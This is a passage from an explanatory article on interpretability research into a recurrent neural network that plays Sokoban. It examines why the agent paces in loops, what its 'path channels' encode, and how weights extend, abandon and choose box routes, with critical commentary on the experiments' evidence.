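Taufeeque and colleagues emphasise the second row and write that plans change 60% faster during loops. The medium levels show a similar difference, with a gain of 1.40 points per step in loops and 0.84 outside them. But a plan that starts with a lower F1 score has more room to improve. On the hard levels, the F1 score in a loop starts 48.9 points below perfect and rises by 0.96 points per step, closing about 2.0% of the gap. Outside loops, it starts 31.9 points below perfect and rises by 0.60 points per step, closing about 1.9%. Relative to what is left to correct, the plan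 improves at almost the same rate whether or not the agent is walking in a loop.

The difference in plan length may also have a simpler cause, since pushing a box shortens the plan and a pacing agent pushes nothing. Each push moves a box one square along its planned route, which removes one square from the plan. If the agent pushed a box on a third of the steps outside loops, that alone would account for half of the 0.66-square difference.

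There is little sign that the network plans faster while the agent walks in circles, but the circling can still be useful. The network improves its plan at every step, so the extra steps let some of that improvement happen before the agent makes a push it can't undo.

### Replacing the walk with a wait

If the agent walks in circles to gain computation time, it should stop when it gets that time without having to move. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six thinking steps at the start of each level, and about 75% of the loops that normally begin in the first five steps disappeared.

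The researchers also tested loops one at a time, including those in the middle of a game. Just before the agent would have started a loop of $N$ steps, they gave it $N$ thinking steps. In 86.74% of cases, the agent didn't start a loop as soon as it could move again, and in 82.39%, it didn't start one during the next $N$ steps either.

In their post, the team took the 82.39% figure as confirmation that the network uses loops to form a plan. The figure alone is weaker evidence than that, because a pause also disturbs the network's state, and any disturbance might settle a near tie between two routes and keep the agent from turning back.

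A further comparison makes it less likely that waiting merely knocks the agent out of its loop. The researchers checked whether the agent went through the same game states after waiting as it had after walking the loop. In at least 60% of levels, the states were identical for at least the next 30 moves, which is about the length of a typical unfiltered game. Even a harmless detour across open floor would have counted as a mismatch. If waiting had only disturbed the agent, there would be no reason to expect the same 30 moves. The wait and the walk evidently leave the network with much the same plan, so in these levels the loop mainly gives the network time to compute.

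The experiment still doesn't establish that training rewards the loops. If the agent turns back only because its plan is unfinished, extra thinking steps would let it finish the plan and make the same moves without looping first. In that case, the loop is useful when it happens, but training might have left it in place without ever favouring it.

### Making it cheaper to stand still

Taufeeque and colleagues addressed this by training new agents with different incentives. They added an action that lets the agent stand still and gave it a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 points, while the penalty for ordinary moves stayed at 0.1. For each penalty, they trained three agents from different random starting weights for 800 million steps.

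If the agents pace to gain ticks, they should switch to standing still when it is cheaper, since it provides the same three ticks per step. That is what happened. As the cost fell, standing still made up a larger share of the steps spent in loops, while the total number of loop steps stayed roughly constant. (Standing still counts as a loop because the game returns to the same state.)

Standing still is harder to explain as indecision than walking back and forth. An agent undecided between two routes can step left and then right, because each step belongs to one of the routes. Standing still belongs to neither, so indecision alone wouldn't cause it. Training must have made that action more likely in these situations, and the agents used it in place of walking, not in addition to it.

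Waiting lowers an agent's return both by adding step penalties and by delaying later rewards, which are then discounted more. Under the discount used for the original agent, halving the step penalty reduces the total loss from a four-step delay by only about a third in a level that the agent would otherwise be sure to solve in 30 moves. A roughly constant total waiting time is therefore compatible with agents that weigh this loss, although it would also fit agents that need a fixed amount of time regardless of the loss.

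The smaller penalty for standing still also gives the agent a reason to do so that is unrelated to planning. Once a level is deadlocked, the agent can't earn the finishing bonus, and it loses 0.05 points per step by standing still but 0.1 by walking. Hanna and Corrado exclude negative rewards from their model to avoid a similar problem, in which an agent "thinks" only to put off a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues addressed the deadlock problem by excluding all loops that came after a deadlock. This removes the clearest cases, but an agent that is likely to fail a still-solvable level has some of the same incentive.

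The new agents solved between 60% and 70% of levels. The original agent solved 66.6% of the medium validation levels after 500 million training steps and 70.4% after 1 billion. The new agents were therefore competent, but their solve rates differed by up to ten percentage points, and this difference in skill could also affect how often they need to wait. With only three agents per penalty, the experiment is better evidence that standing still replaces walking in circles than that the total of the two stays the same.

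### Loops that are not pacing

Some loops are probably accidents. Some begin when the plan is already good, and many poor plans don't lead to a loop. About a quarter of the early loops still occur when the network is given six thinking steps. These might be accidents, or they might come from levels where six steps are not enough.

Loops after a deadlock have another cause. The original agent can't stand still, and a failed evaluation game lasts 120 steps, so an agent with nothing useful left to do has to keep moving around a small board. It will often return to an earlier state.

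An agent can also loop while pushing boxes. In one training level, the FAR.AI agent tries to get two boxes onto the same target. It pushes one box on, pushes it off to make room for the other, and keeps swapping them indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues report that such cases are rare. More ticks don't help, since the agent gets three more with every step and still doesn't find a plan that sends the boxes to different targets.

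It is also unclear what inside the network starts a loop. The researchers trained a probe on the whole board's state to detect whether the agent was in a loop. It reached an F1 of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always predicts a loop. They concluded that the network probably doesn't represent whether it is in a loop. The test was not ideal because the researchers again left out the first five steps of every game, when most loops begin. The 12.8% baseline implies that only about 7% of the remaining steps were part of a loop.

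The network could pace selectively without a separate signal for "wait here", although Taufeeque and colleagues sometimes call the pacing deliberate. Training could have taught it to push a box only when the stored route is strong enough, and to take some harmless step otherwise. This explanation is a guess, and the experiments on pacing don't test it.

### Why free time still helps

Taufeeque and colleagues think that pacing probably explains why imposed thinking steps help a network that was never given such steps during training. If the network paced during training, it often received several boards in a row that differed only in the player's position. Training could then reward weights that kept improving the plan over those steps. The network would use the same ability when an experimenter repeats the first board.

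An agent that can pace whenever it needs more time can still gain from the experimenters' thinking steps on levels where pacing isn't worth the delay, because those steps don't incur the discount that pacing does. By the estimate above, a six-step loop is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of success by at least $1/0.97^6 \approx 1.20$. Six thinking steps multiply the agent's success rate on medium levels by only about 1.06. An agent trained to maximise its discounted reward should therefore not pace for six steps on every medium level, even though it would solve more of them.

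This benefit declines later in training on medium levels, possibly because the agent gets better at timing its pacing. Counting the loops in copies of the agent saved during training would test this explanation. If it is right, then as training continues, the loops should become more concentrated on the levels that the agent fails when it is kept from pacing.

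## Path channels and what happens when they are overwritten

The researchers had to train a probe on thousands of recorded positions to follow the FAR.AI agent's plan while it walked in circles, but they later found that they could read much of the plan without one. In a paper they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues examined every channel in the agent's hidden state. Many of the channels, which they call path channels, were active along the routes that a box or the agent would later take. About half of these path channels each represented a single direction.

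### A route in two channels

Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate the idea with a box that goes two squares down and then two squares right. The layout below adds a player to their example. The box starts on a, the player is on P, and T is the target:

```
.  P  .  .
.  a  .  .
e  b  .  .
f  c  d  T
```

A channel for "box down" is active on a and b, and a channel for "box right" is active on c and d. As with the probes' arrows, the box's position determines the order of the moves. The box moves down while it is on a or b, and right once it reaches c. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, calls this a state-action representation.

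The FAR.AI probe combined up to 192 numbers at a square to produce one arrow, while in this example a single number is enough. The example is simplified, since the real network has three to six box channels for each direction.

### What the 96 channels hold

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 hidden-state channels, 32 per layer, by eye and sorted them into seven groups:

| Group | What the channels mark | Number |
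|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares that a box will leave in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares that the agent will leave in one particular direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's next move, at the agent's own square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The agent's next move, across the whole board | 4 |
| Objects | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
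| Unexplained | No pattern that the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. There are three box channels for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. The agent channels number three, two, one and four for the same directions. Sokoban's rules are the same in all four directions, so these differences probably arose by chance in training.

The labels simplify what the researchers saw. Some channels mark a move with a strongly negative number instead of a positive one. One combined channel in the second layer is positive where a box will go left and negative where a box will go right. A box-right channel in the same layer responds mainly to pushes that end on a target. The researchers put question marks in their notes on individual channels, and describe one combined channel as unclear, except that one square in it seems to track the passage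 of time.

Most channels are also offset from the squares they represent. For example, one box-up channel marks the square above the one that the box will leave. To find each offset, the team shifted the channel by up to two squares along each axis and kept the position where its activity best matched the board and the future moves. According to the published list, only 25 of the 96 channels need no correction. Nearly all the others are one square too high, one too far left, or both.

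The same matching procedure provided a check on the labels. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity with a weighted sum of 17 yes-or-no facts about a square. Five describe the present board, such as whether the square holds a box or an empty target. The other twelve describe the future: the directions in which a box and the agent will leave the square, and the agent's next action. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activity, in per cent:

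| Group | Present board only | With future moves added |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20.8 | 66.4 |
| Agent movement and next action | 13.3 | 50.8 |
| Combined path | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Objects | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Unexplained | 15.5 | 40.2 |

(The paper's text puts the correlations in the first column below 20% for all channels, which its own table contradicts.)

Facts about the future help predict the box channels, while the object channels depend almost entirely on the present board. A correlation of 66.4% is still modest, since squaring it suggests that the 17 facts account for somewhat less than half of the variation in a typical box channel. Correlations for single box channels range from 36% to 86%. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the correlations as lower bounds, because a yes-or-no fact can't match activity that builds up gradually. A channel may also be active along a route that the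 network later drops, and this method counts that as an error even if the channel's label is right.

The paper gives too little attention to the last row, where adding future moves raises the correlation for the unexplained channels by about 25 points, the same gain as for the combined ones. By this measure, the unexplained channels also contain information about future moves, and the division between the two groups depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. The box and agent labels are more reliable, since a simple automatic rule, which the team wrote to label other networks trained in the same way, recovered them with an F1 of 73.7%.

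### Moves soon and moves later

Taufeeque and colleagues next measured how far ahead each path channel predicts. For each channel and delay, they computed how reliably the channel was more active at squares where the move would happen that many steps later than at squares where it wouldn't. Some channels, which they call short-term, do well for moves up to about 10 steps away and then get worse. Others, which they call long-term, do best for moves about 10 to 50 steps away.

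Long-term channels let the network store two plans for one square, which the probes' box-direction labels can't represent. Suppose that in the layout above, a second box will later pass through c on its way down. The plan for c is then "right" for the first box and "down" for the second. The long-term down channel becomes active at c well before the first box arrives, while the short-term down channel becomes active only after the first box has passed. The transfer from the long-term to the short-term channel happens mainly through the gate $j$, which sets how much new content enters a layer's memory.

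On average, the long-term activity fades after the first box has passed. The exception is the one long-term channel for box moves up, which stays active after the short-term channels for the same moves have started, according to the researchers' notes.

Seven of the 20 box channels are long-term, but only one of the 10 agent channels is. This fits the view of Bush and colleagues, based on the Cambridge agent, that the network plans the box routes first and then fits the agent's moves around them. Such a network would have less need to store the agent's moves far in advance.

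### Erasing what the channels remember

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their contents should make the agent play badly. Replacing the whole hidden state with its average value, as in the tests of the gates, damages too much at once to show where the plan is stored.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore used a gentler method. They set the chosen channels' stored values to zero and had the network recompute them from only the previous board and the channels left intact. The network recovers whatever it can work out in a single step but loses what the chosen channels had built up over earlier steps. This also keeps the channels' activity closer to what occurred in training than a permanent zero would.

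Erasing the 59 path channels in this way cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the team also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The paper doesn't make clear whether these drops are percentage points or proportions of the original rate. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate from 76.6% to about 19% if they are percentage points, or to about 32% if they are proportions.

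The comparison between equal numbers of channels is the most informative, and the difference is large. It shows that the network relies on the path channels to carry information from move to move that it can't rebuild in one step. This information is probably a set of routes that the network is still developing.

The small drop for the other 37 channels is less surprising. Eight of them mark objects, which the network can see again on the board, and another eight hold a next action that is out of date one move later. Erasing the past values of these channels should do little harm, even if their current values are important. For example, when the researchers disabled one of the object channels, the outcome changed on 18 of 20 levels.

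The test also groups the box channels with 29 combined channels whose labels are much looser. Erasing only the 20 box channels would have shown how much of the lost performance depends on the stored box routes.

### From a box's route to the agent's next move

Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network gets from a box route to the direction the agent should step, which the route alone doesn't specify.

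To push a box down, the player has to stand on the square above it. The network's second layer copies activity from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel and shifts it up one square. In the layout, "box down" on a and b becomes "player down" on P and a. The researchers show this for moves down. For moves right, the same step would shift the activity one square left, so "box right" on c and d would become "player right" on f and c.

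These shifts supply four of the six moves that the player needs:

| Square | Box leaves | Player leaves | Where the player's direction comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | | down | box route, shifted up |
| a | down | down | box route, shifted up |
| b | down | left | walking path |
| e | | down | walking path |
| f | | right | box route, shifted left |
| c | right | right | box route, shifted left |
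| d | right | | |

After two pushes down, the player is on b and the box is on c. The player then has to walk two squares around the box to f before pushing right. These moves aren't part of the box's route, so the network has to fill them in separately. The agent channels have their own weights that extend a walking path square by square, much as the box channels' weights extend box routes.

The copying step also has to change the sign, because this box-down channel marks its moves with negative numbers and the agent-down channel uses positive ones. The weights make both the proposed content $i$ and the output gate $o$ negative, and the hidden state is roughly their product, so it comes out positive.

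The four next-action channels then pick out the direction at the player's current square. At the start of the example, the channel for down would be active at P. The next-action channels must exclude the other squares of the walking path. The long-term channel for agent moves right helps by inhibiting the next-action channel for right at squares the player will reach only much later. The forget gate, which matters little elsewhere in this network, helps the next-action channels accumulate their signal.

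Finally, the four pooled channels spread the chosen move over the entire board by the last of the three ticks, so every square in the example would carry "down". This helps the last part of the network, which receives the top layer as one long list of numbers and would otherwise have to locate the player's square in it.

The positions of the channels fit this order. According to the published list, nine of the 20 box channels are in the first layer, seven in the second and four in the third. All eight next-action channels are in the third layer.

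On a board with four boxes, the box channels hold several routes at once, so the network has to determine which box the agent pushes now. The agent sometimes moves one box a few squares, then another, then goes back to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues don't yet know how or when the network makes these switches.

### Overwriting the channels

The researchers then tested whether changing a channel changes the move. They took 10,000 moves from Boxoban games and altered the channels' activity according to their labels, trying to make the agent do something other than what it was about to do. As in their best-case test with probes, they counted a position as a success if the agent took any of the alternative actions that they aimed for. The last two rows give the best-case scores that Taufeeque and colleagues had obtained with probes in the earlier study:

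| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Next-action channels | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the 99.7% as state of the art compared with the probes, but it is the least informative score about planning. The pooled channels are the last signal before the network outputs a move, so overwriting them will change the move whether or not the network had a plan. The high score confirms that the team labelled these channels correctly.

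The 86.3% for box channels is lower but matters more, because it tests the link between the stored route and the agent's moves. These channels are active many steps before a push, so they hold information about the future. Their labels concern boxes, but the network outputs moves for the agent, so an edit works only if the network converts the new box direction into the matching agent move.

If an edit only made the agent move at random, at least one of three attempts would still succeed in about 58% of positions. The success rate for the box channels is far above that, but the rate for the agent channels is slightly below it, at 53.2%. That rate alone doesn't show whether edits to the agent channels control the agent or just confuse it. Results for random edits of the same size would have helped.

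A low score for the agent channels is not surprising, because the test included pushes, where the box route takes priority. Editing the agent channels along with the box channels added only 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

All of these scores concern a single move. If an edit at c makes the agent push the box up instead of right, the test counts a success, even if the agent brings the box straight back on the next few moves. The agent doesn't have to take the box along a new route or finish the level. The Cambridge experiment with long and short routes did require that, but on levels built for the purpose. So the 86.3% is good evidence that a stored box direction controls the push at that square, but it doesn't show how reliably an experimenter could replace a complete route on a crowded board.

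### Why the probes did worse

For boxes, the channels score only 3.8 points higher than the probe, and the margins of error overlap slightly. For the agent's own direction, the channels' score is more than double the probe's.

Taufeeque and colleagues blame the weight that probes give to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The arithmetic of the edit shows how much this can matter. To raise a probe's score by an amount $\Delta$ with the smallest possible change, the experimenter changes channel $i$ by $p_i \Delta / \lVert p \rVert^2$, where $p_i$ is the probe's weight on it. That channel then contributes

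$$p_i \cdot \frac{p_i\,\Delta}{\lVert p \rVert^2} = \frac{p_i^2}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\Delta$$

to the rise. Suppose a probe has a weight of 3 on a path channel and 4 on a channel that only correlates with it. To raise the score by 25, the edit changes the path channel by 3 and the other channel by 4. The path channel provides just 9 of the 25 points. An experimenter who knew which channel mattered would leave the other one alone and change the path channel by about 8.3 to reach the same score. Aiming for a higher score would also move the path channel further, but it would push the other channel further from its normal values at the same time.

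Two other features of the network may have added to the problem. The FAR.AI probes read one square at a time, but most channels are offset by one square, so an edit at the box's square can change a value that belongs to a neighbouring square. The network also keeps several copies of each direction. The penalty on large weights tends to produce a probe that uses only a few of the copies, which is enough for prediction because the copies match. After an edit, the unused copies still hold the old direction.

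The correlation problem is probably worse for the agent's path, because the box routes determine so much of it. In the layout, the player leaves both a and c in the same direction as the box did. A probe can therefore predict many of the agent's moves correctly by reading the box channels at the same square. But when the experimenter changes a box direction at the player's square, there is no box there to push.

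## How the network extends, rejects and chooses routes

The path channels hold the FAR.AI agent's routes, and the weights between those channels build the routes. Taufeeque and colleagues read the weights directly to work out how. They also tried several standard tools, such as pruning (removing parts of a network to see which ones matter) and an automated search for circuits, but these didn't work well on this network.

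The network starts short pieces of route at boxes, targets and the player, then lengthens them square by square until something blocks them. Where a box could leave a square in more than one direction, the directions suppress each other until only one is left. The network does all of this across the whole board at once, using the same weights at every square.

### Where a route starts

Because the encoder has no nonlinear step, one can multiply its weights with a gate's weights to get a single 9×9 filter from the picture to the gate. This filter covers four squares in each direction and shows what activates a channel before the network does any other computation.

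The filters in the first layer's box channels respond to objects that lie in line with the channel's direction. A box-right channel becomes active on a few squares to the right of a box, because a box pushed right would travel over them. It also becomes active on a few squares to the left of a target, because a box pushed right onto the target has to come from there. One simpler box-right channel starts routes only on the squares where a box or the player stands.

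The filters do not account for whether a box can reach a target or which target each box should go to. A filter that responds to one box responds to any other, which fits the observation that the Cambridge agent formed routes for a fifth and a sixth box after training with only four.

### Weights that lengthen a route

A convolution connects one channel to another through a kernel, a 3×3 grid of weights. If $h_A$ is the activity of channel $A$, its contribution to channel $B$ at the square in column $x$ and row $y$ is

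$$u_B(x,y) = \sum_{m=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1} k_{m,n}\, h_A(x+m,\, y+n).$$

The weight $k_{0,0}$ applies to the square itself, and the other eight weights apply to its neighbours. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many kernels between path channels follow the geometry of a push, and they call these plan extension kernels. Straight kernels connect channels for the same direction, and turning kernels connect channels for different directions.

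The table shows what this means for "box right" at one square, a box's possible next push there. It leaves out the offsets of the channels and gives only the turns to and from "down":

| Activity | Effect on "right" at this square | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" on the square to the left | Strong increase | A box arrives from the left and keeps going |
| "Right" on the square to the right | Strong increase | A box that leaves the next square to the right may have come from here |
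| "Down" on the square above | Weaker increase | A box arrives from above and turns |
| "Down" on the square to the right | Weaker increase | A box that leaves the next square downward may have come from here |
| "Down" on this square | Decrease | The box can make only one of the two pushes next |

The first and third rows extend a route forward from a box, while the second and fourth extend it backward from a target. A single turning kernel contains the weights for both kinds of turn. The agent channels have similar kernels for the player's walking path.

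The kernels that extend a route straight ahead have larger weights than those that turn it, so a route tends to turn only where it can't continue straight. This may be why, in the nearly empty level, the FAR.AI agent replaced an edited box route with one that had fewer turns.

Bush and colleagues had seen routes grow from both ends in the Cambridge agent, but only in pictures that they made with a probe. The kernels are independent evidence, because they come from the weights of a different agent and don't depend on a probe. (The pattern is also easy to miss. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents the Cambridge team's question and trained network, and the agents recovered about three quarters of the findings but not this one.)

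The network keeps copies of each direction in several layers, so a route can grow in every layer and therefore more than once per tick. On a 20×20 level, the routes had grown 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target in what the paper calls the first four steps. "Steps" probably means ticks here, because the picture it refers to shows step 1, tick 0, which is the fourth tick when both counts start at zero. That would be about two squares per tick at each end, including the few squares that the encoder's filters supply immediately.

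Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model, a rule for which position follows from each move. The qualifier "part of" is needed because the kernels encode where a push takes a box when nothing is in the way, but don't produce a picture of the next board.

### Where a route stops

With these weights alone, a route would run on past its target and through walls. Take a box that has to go three squares to the right:

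```
z  B  1  2  T  y
```

The finished route has "right" on B, 1 and 2. The forward weights would also put "right" on the target T, then on y. The backward weights would put "right" on z, behind the box, as if the box had come from there.

Negative contributions cancel this spillover. They come from the encoder's filters, which respond to the objects in the picture, and from the channels that mark objects such as targets. Taufeeque and colleagues show this in one of the second layer's box-right channels, where the extension weights applied to a finished route produce activity beyond both ends, and the encoder and the first layer's target channels contribute negative values in the same places. Walls stop a route in the same way.

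The encoder also removes moves that the agent has already made. When the player or a box appears on a new square, filters with the opposite sign to the stored route cancel the move just made at the next tick. The route therefore shortens from the front as the agent follows it, and the stopping signals around the box's new position keep the extension weights from restoring the erased moves.

### Two equally good routes

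In the simplified layout below (not one of the published levels), box B can reach target T by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes take six pushes. The floor around the picture is open, so the player can get to any side of the box.

```
B  1  2  3
a  #  #  4
b  #  #  5
c  d  e  T
```

Suppose that each end of a route grows by one square per tick, which is slower than the real network. The network would then complete both routes by the end of the third tick:

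| Tick | Added to the down-right route | Added to the right-down route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "down" on B, "right" on e | "right" on B, "down" on 5 |
| 2 | "down" on a, "right" on d | "right" on 1, "down" on 4 |
| 3 | "down" on b, "right" on c | "right" on 2, "down" on 3 |

The routes conflict only at B, where both "down" and "right" are now active. Negative weights connect the short-term channels for different directions at the same square, so each direction reduces the other, and the stronger one reduces the weaker one more. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all.

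A small calculation shows how quickly such a contest can end. Suppose that at each tick, a direction's new activity is 1.5 times its own activity minus 0.5 times its rival's, and that activity can't go below 0 or above 1. These numbers are made up, and the real network uses several channels and gates for the same job. If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, the difference between them doubles at every tick until one reaches the limit. The last two columns show what happens without the negative term:

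| Tick | "Down" | "Right" | "Down", links cut | "Right", links cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An exact tie would never end under this rule, but one is unlikely in the trained network because the weights for the four directions differ slightly.

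Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes of this kind and saw the same pattern. Both routes started with similar activity, but the slightly stronger one, down and then right, took over during steps 1 and 2 and switched the other off. When the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero and ran the level again, both routes stayed active. In their talk slides, they write that the network could no longer select a plan.

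Cutting all the weights between two directions also removes the turning kernels between them. This probably matters little in the level tested, because a straight leg from the box and a straight leg from the target can meet at the corner without either turning. The test is therefore good evidence that these weights determine which route the network chooses, though it used only one constructed level.

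The suppression acts only at squares where two directions compete, but the extension kernels can clear the rest of the losing route. Once "right" at B is zero or negative, the forward weights no longer support "right" on square 1, then on square 2, and so on along the route.

Long-term channels don't compete in this way, so a later push stored there doesn't interfere with the next one. When the next push at a square is "right" and a later one is "down", the short-term "right" channel sends a large negative signal to the gate $j$ of a short-term "down" channel. If the inputs to that gate sum to −4, for example, only $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.02$ of the new content gets through. After the first push, the encoder cancels "right", the gate opens, and the long-term "down" signal passes into the short-term "down" channel.

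The winner-takes-all weights were complete by about 19 million training steps, roughly 1% of the 2 billion total. Much of the agent's improvement on medium levels therefore came after it had a way of choosing between routes.

### A route that runs into a wall

Choosing the stronger direction at each square can lead a route into a dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network gets out of one on the 20×20 level, which has three important points, D1, D2 and D3. (On a board of this size, a small replacement takes over from the network's last stage.)

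A route grows backward from the target and reaches D1, where it can continue up or turn left. The box will travel in the opposite direction, so the upward branch uses a box-down channel and the left branch uses a box-right channel. The straight kernels add more activity to the upward branch than the turning kernels add to the left branch, so the route continues up. At D2 it meets a wall, turns left, and continues in the box-right channel until it meets another wall at D3.

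At this wall, the output gate $o$ in the box-right channel becomes strongly negative. Activity that would have extended the route can then become negative too. The extension kernels carry this negative value back along the route because they copy values to the next square whatever their sign, so the weights that lengthen a route can also erase it.

For a square $s$ in the middle of a stretch of "right" pushes, the straight kernels contribute

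$$u_s = \alpha\, h_{\text{left}} + \beta\, h_{\text{right}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the forward weight and $\beta$ the backward weight. Suppose both weights are 1 and every square on the route has an activity of 1, so that $u_s = 2$. If the square next to the wall has −1.5 on its left, its own contribution falls to −0.5. If that becomes its new activity, the following square gets −0.5 from its left and 1 from its right. Its total falls from 2 to 0.5, and the loss moves on to the next square.

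In the published level, the route had grown backward from D1 to D3, so the forward weights carry the negative value from D3 toward D2. This weakens the upward branch at D1 until the left branch can become active. The left branch then grows and joins the route coming from the box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this backtracking. The slides show the route meeting the wall at step 5, tick 1, and the corrected route 12 ticks later, at step 9, tick 1.

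Classical backtracking programs usually record the junctions that still have an untried branch and return to the latest one. The network doesn't need this record because its turning kernels make the left branch at D1 available at every tick, and that branch takes over when the one suppressing it becomes weak enough.

The researchers tested this explanation by making the values at the wall squares near D3 positive, using their absolute values. The route no longer retreated. At the tick when the unedited network had found the correct route, the edited network's route ran straight through the wall.

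They then applied the same edit to positions from 512 levels. They chose cases where the activity at a square on a route fell by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square had a negative value in the same path channel. They made the neighbour's value positive and counted a success if the activity on the route no longer fell. The edit succeeded in 85.1% (±5.0 points) of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% (±3.3 points) for short-term channels.

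All of these squares lost activity in the unedited network, so the success rate without the edit would be zero, and even the lower figure is a real effect. The gap between the two figures fits what the channels do. Long-term channels are outside the winner-takes-all contest, so a sudden fall in their activity most likely comes from a negative value spreading along the route. In short-term channels, a square can also lose activity because another direction suppresses it, because separate rules keep boxes out of deadlocks, or because the agent has just made the push. Changing the neighbour doesn't remove any of these other causes. Taufeeque and colleagues expect that filtering out such cases would raise the short-term figure.

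However, the edit replaces the negative value with a positive one, which the extension kernels then use to support the route. Some squares may have kept their activity because of this added support, not because the negative value was removed. Setting the neighbour to zero would have separated the two effects. The test also starts from cases with a negative neighbour, so it doesn't measure what share of all abandoned routes disappear this way.

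The 2019 output gate can't be negative, so a network that uses it would have to produce the negative values through its cell state. This is one reason not to assume that the Cambridge agent drops its routes in exactly the same way, even though pictures of its abandoned routes look similar.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from an earlier FAR.AI project, describes a simpler version of the same idea. A recurrent convolutional network trained on 9×9 mazes learned to mark the path between two points, and the post follows its output on a 33×33 maze. Positive values spread from the start and the goal, and negative values spread from the dead ends. At a junction, the spreading pauses until only one branch is still open. The junction then becomes negative if all the other branches are negative, and positive if one of them is positive. These mazes have only one path between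 any two points, so whatever remains after the dead ends have filled up is the path. A Sokoban box often has several workable routes, so besides erasing the bad ones, the network needs winner-takes-all to choose among the rest.

### The first finished route usually wins

This procedure doesn't measure the length of a whole route. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network chooses the first workable route it completes, so they built a level to check, in which a box can reach its target by a 13-square route on the left or a 7-square route on the right.

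If the network builds both routes from nothing, the shorter one has a large head start. With one square added at each end per layer computation, a 7-square route closes after four computations and a 13-square route after seven. The researchers removed this advantage by writing most of both routes into the hidden state before the game began:

| Squares missing from the 13-square route | Squares missing from the 7-square route | Route that wins |
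|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

In the first case, both routes reach the target. The longer one has more activity when it arrives, because straight kernels fill in its last squares, and it then suppresses the shorter one. Its six extra pushes would lower the agent's score by at least 0.6 points. In the second case, the longer route has one more square to fill in, and the network chooses the shorter route.

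The number of missing squares can explain why the winner changes, but length can't, because it is the same in both cases. The route closer to completion wins, and if both are equally close, the stronger one wins. In ordinary play, the network usually completes the shortest route first, so the agent looks as if it were comparing lengths. Exceptions are likely where the shortest route has many turns, because turning kernels pass on less activity than straight ones.

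This is a single constructed level, and the network might never reach the preset state by itself. The reverse case, in which straight kernels supply the last two squares of the *shorter* route, would have been a useful addition. If activity on arrival decides ties, the shorter route should then win when two squares are missing from each route.

The result also suggests why the Cambridge agent sometimes kept its old route after Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route. If it works like the FAR.AI agent, a finished route suppresses any new route at the squares where they compete, so the agent needs no special mark for a complete route. A new route with fewer turns could still become stronger, which may have happened when the agent did switch.

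### What the weights leave unexplained

This account covers how the network plans a route for a single box, but much of the coordination between boxes remains unexplained, including how the FAR.AI agent switches from one partly moved box to another.

It is also unclear how the network assigns boxes to targets. Winner-takes-all suppresses competing directions at a single square, but two boxes can approach the same target from opposite sides without their routes sharing a square, and it wouldn't resolve that conflict. Yet the Cambridge agent resolved a conflict over a target within a few ticks.

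The extension kernels describe only where the box goes, so they also leave the player's access to the box unexplained. The Cambridge agent dropped two routes that couldn't work because the player couldn't reach the side it had to push from. A filter could detect a wall directly behind a box and supply a negative value there. It is harder to see how a local signal could indicate that the square behind the box is free but the player can't reach it.

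Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network switch routes, and these switches don't track which route is best. Winner-takes-all may be part of the reason, since it turns a small difference in strength into a complete win. In the calculation above, starting "down" at 0.49 and "right" at 0.51 would have reversed the outcome. But this would explain only choices between routes of nearly equal strength, and nobody has checked whether the puzzling choices are of that kind.

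## Tests on other networks, larger boards and another game

The account of how routes grow, retreat and compete comes from the weights of one trained network. A network trained from different random starting weights might solve the same levels in another way. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore examined four more DRC(3,3) networks that differ from the FAR.AI agent only in their training run.

### Four more training runs

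The researchers sorted each network's channels with their automatic rule rather than by eye. On the original network, the rule had matched their hand labels for box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7%. For each channel and direction, the rule compares pairs of squares, one where a box or the agent will later move that way and one where it won't. If the channel is more active on the first square in over 95% of pairs, the rule labels it with that move. The rule also tries shifted positions and reversed signs, since many channels are offset or mark moves with negative numbers.

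On the original network, the rule also found all four pooled next-action channels and three of the four next-action channels. These are the counts for all five networks, with the hand labels for comparison:

| Network | Box | Agent | Of these, long-term | Next action | Pooled next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
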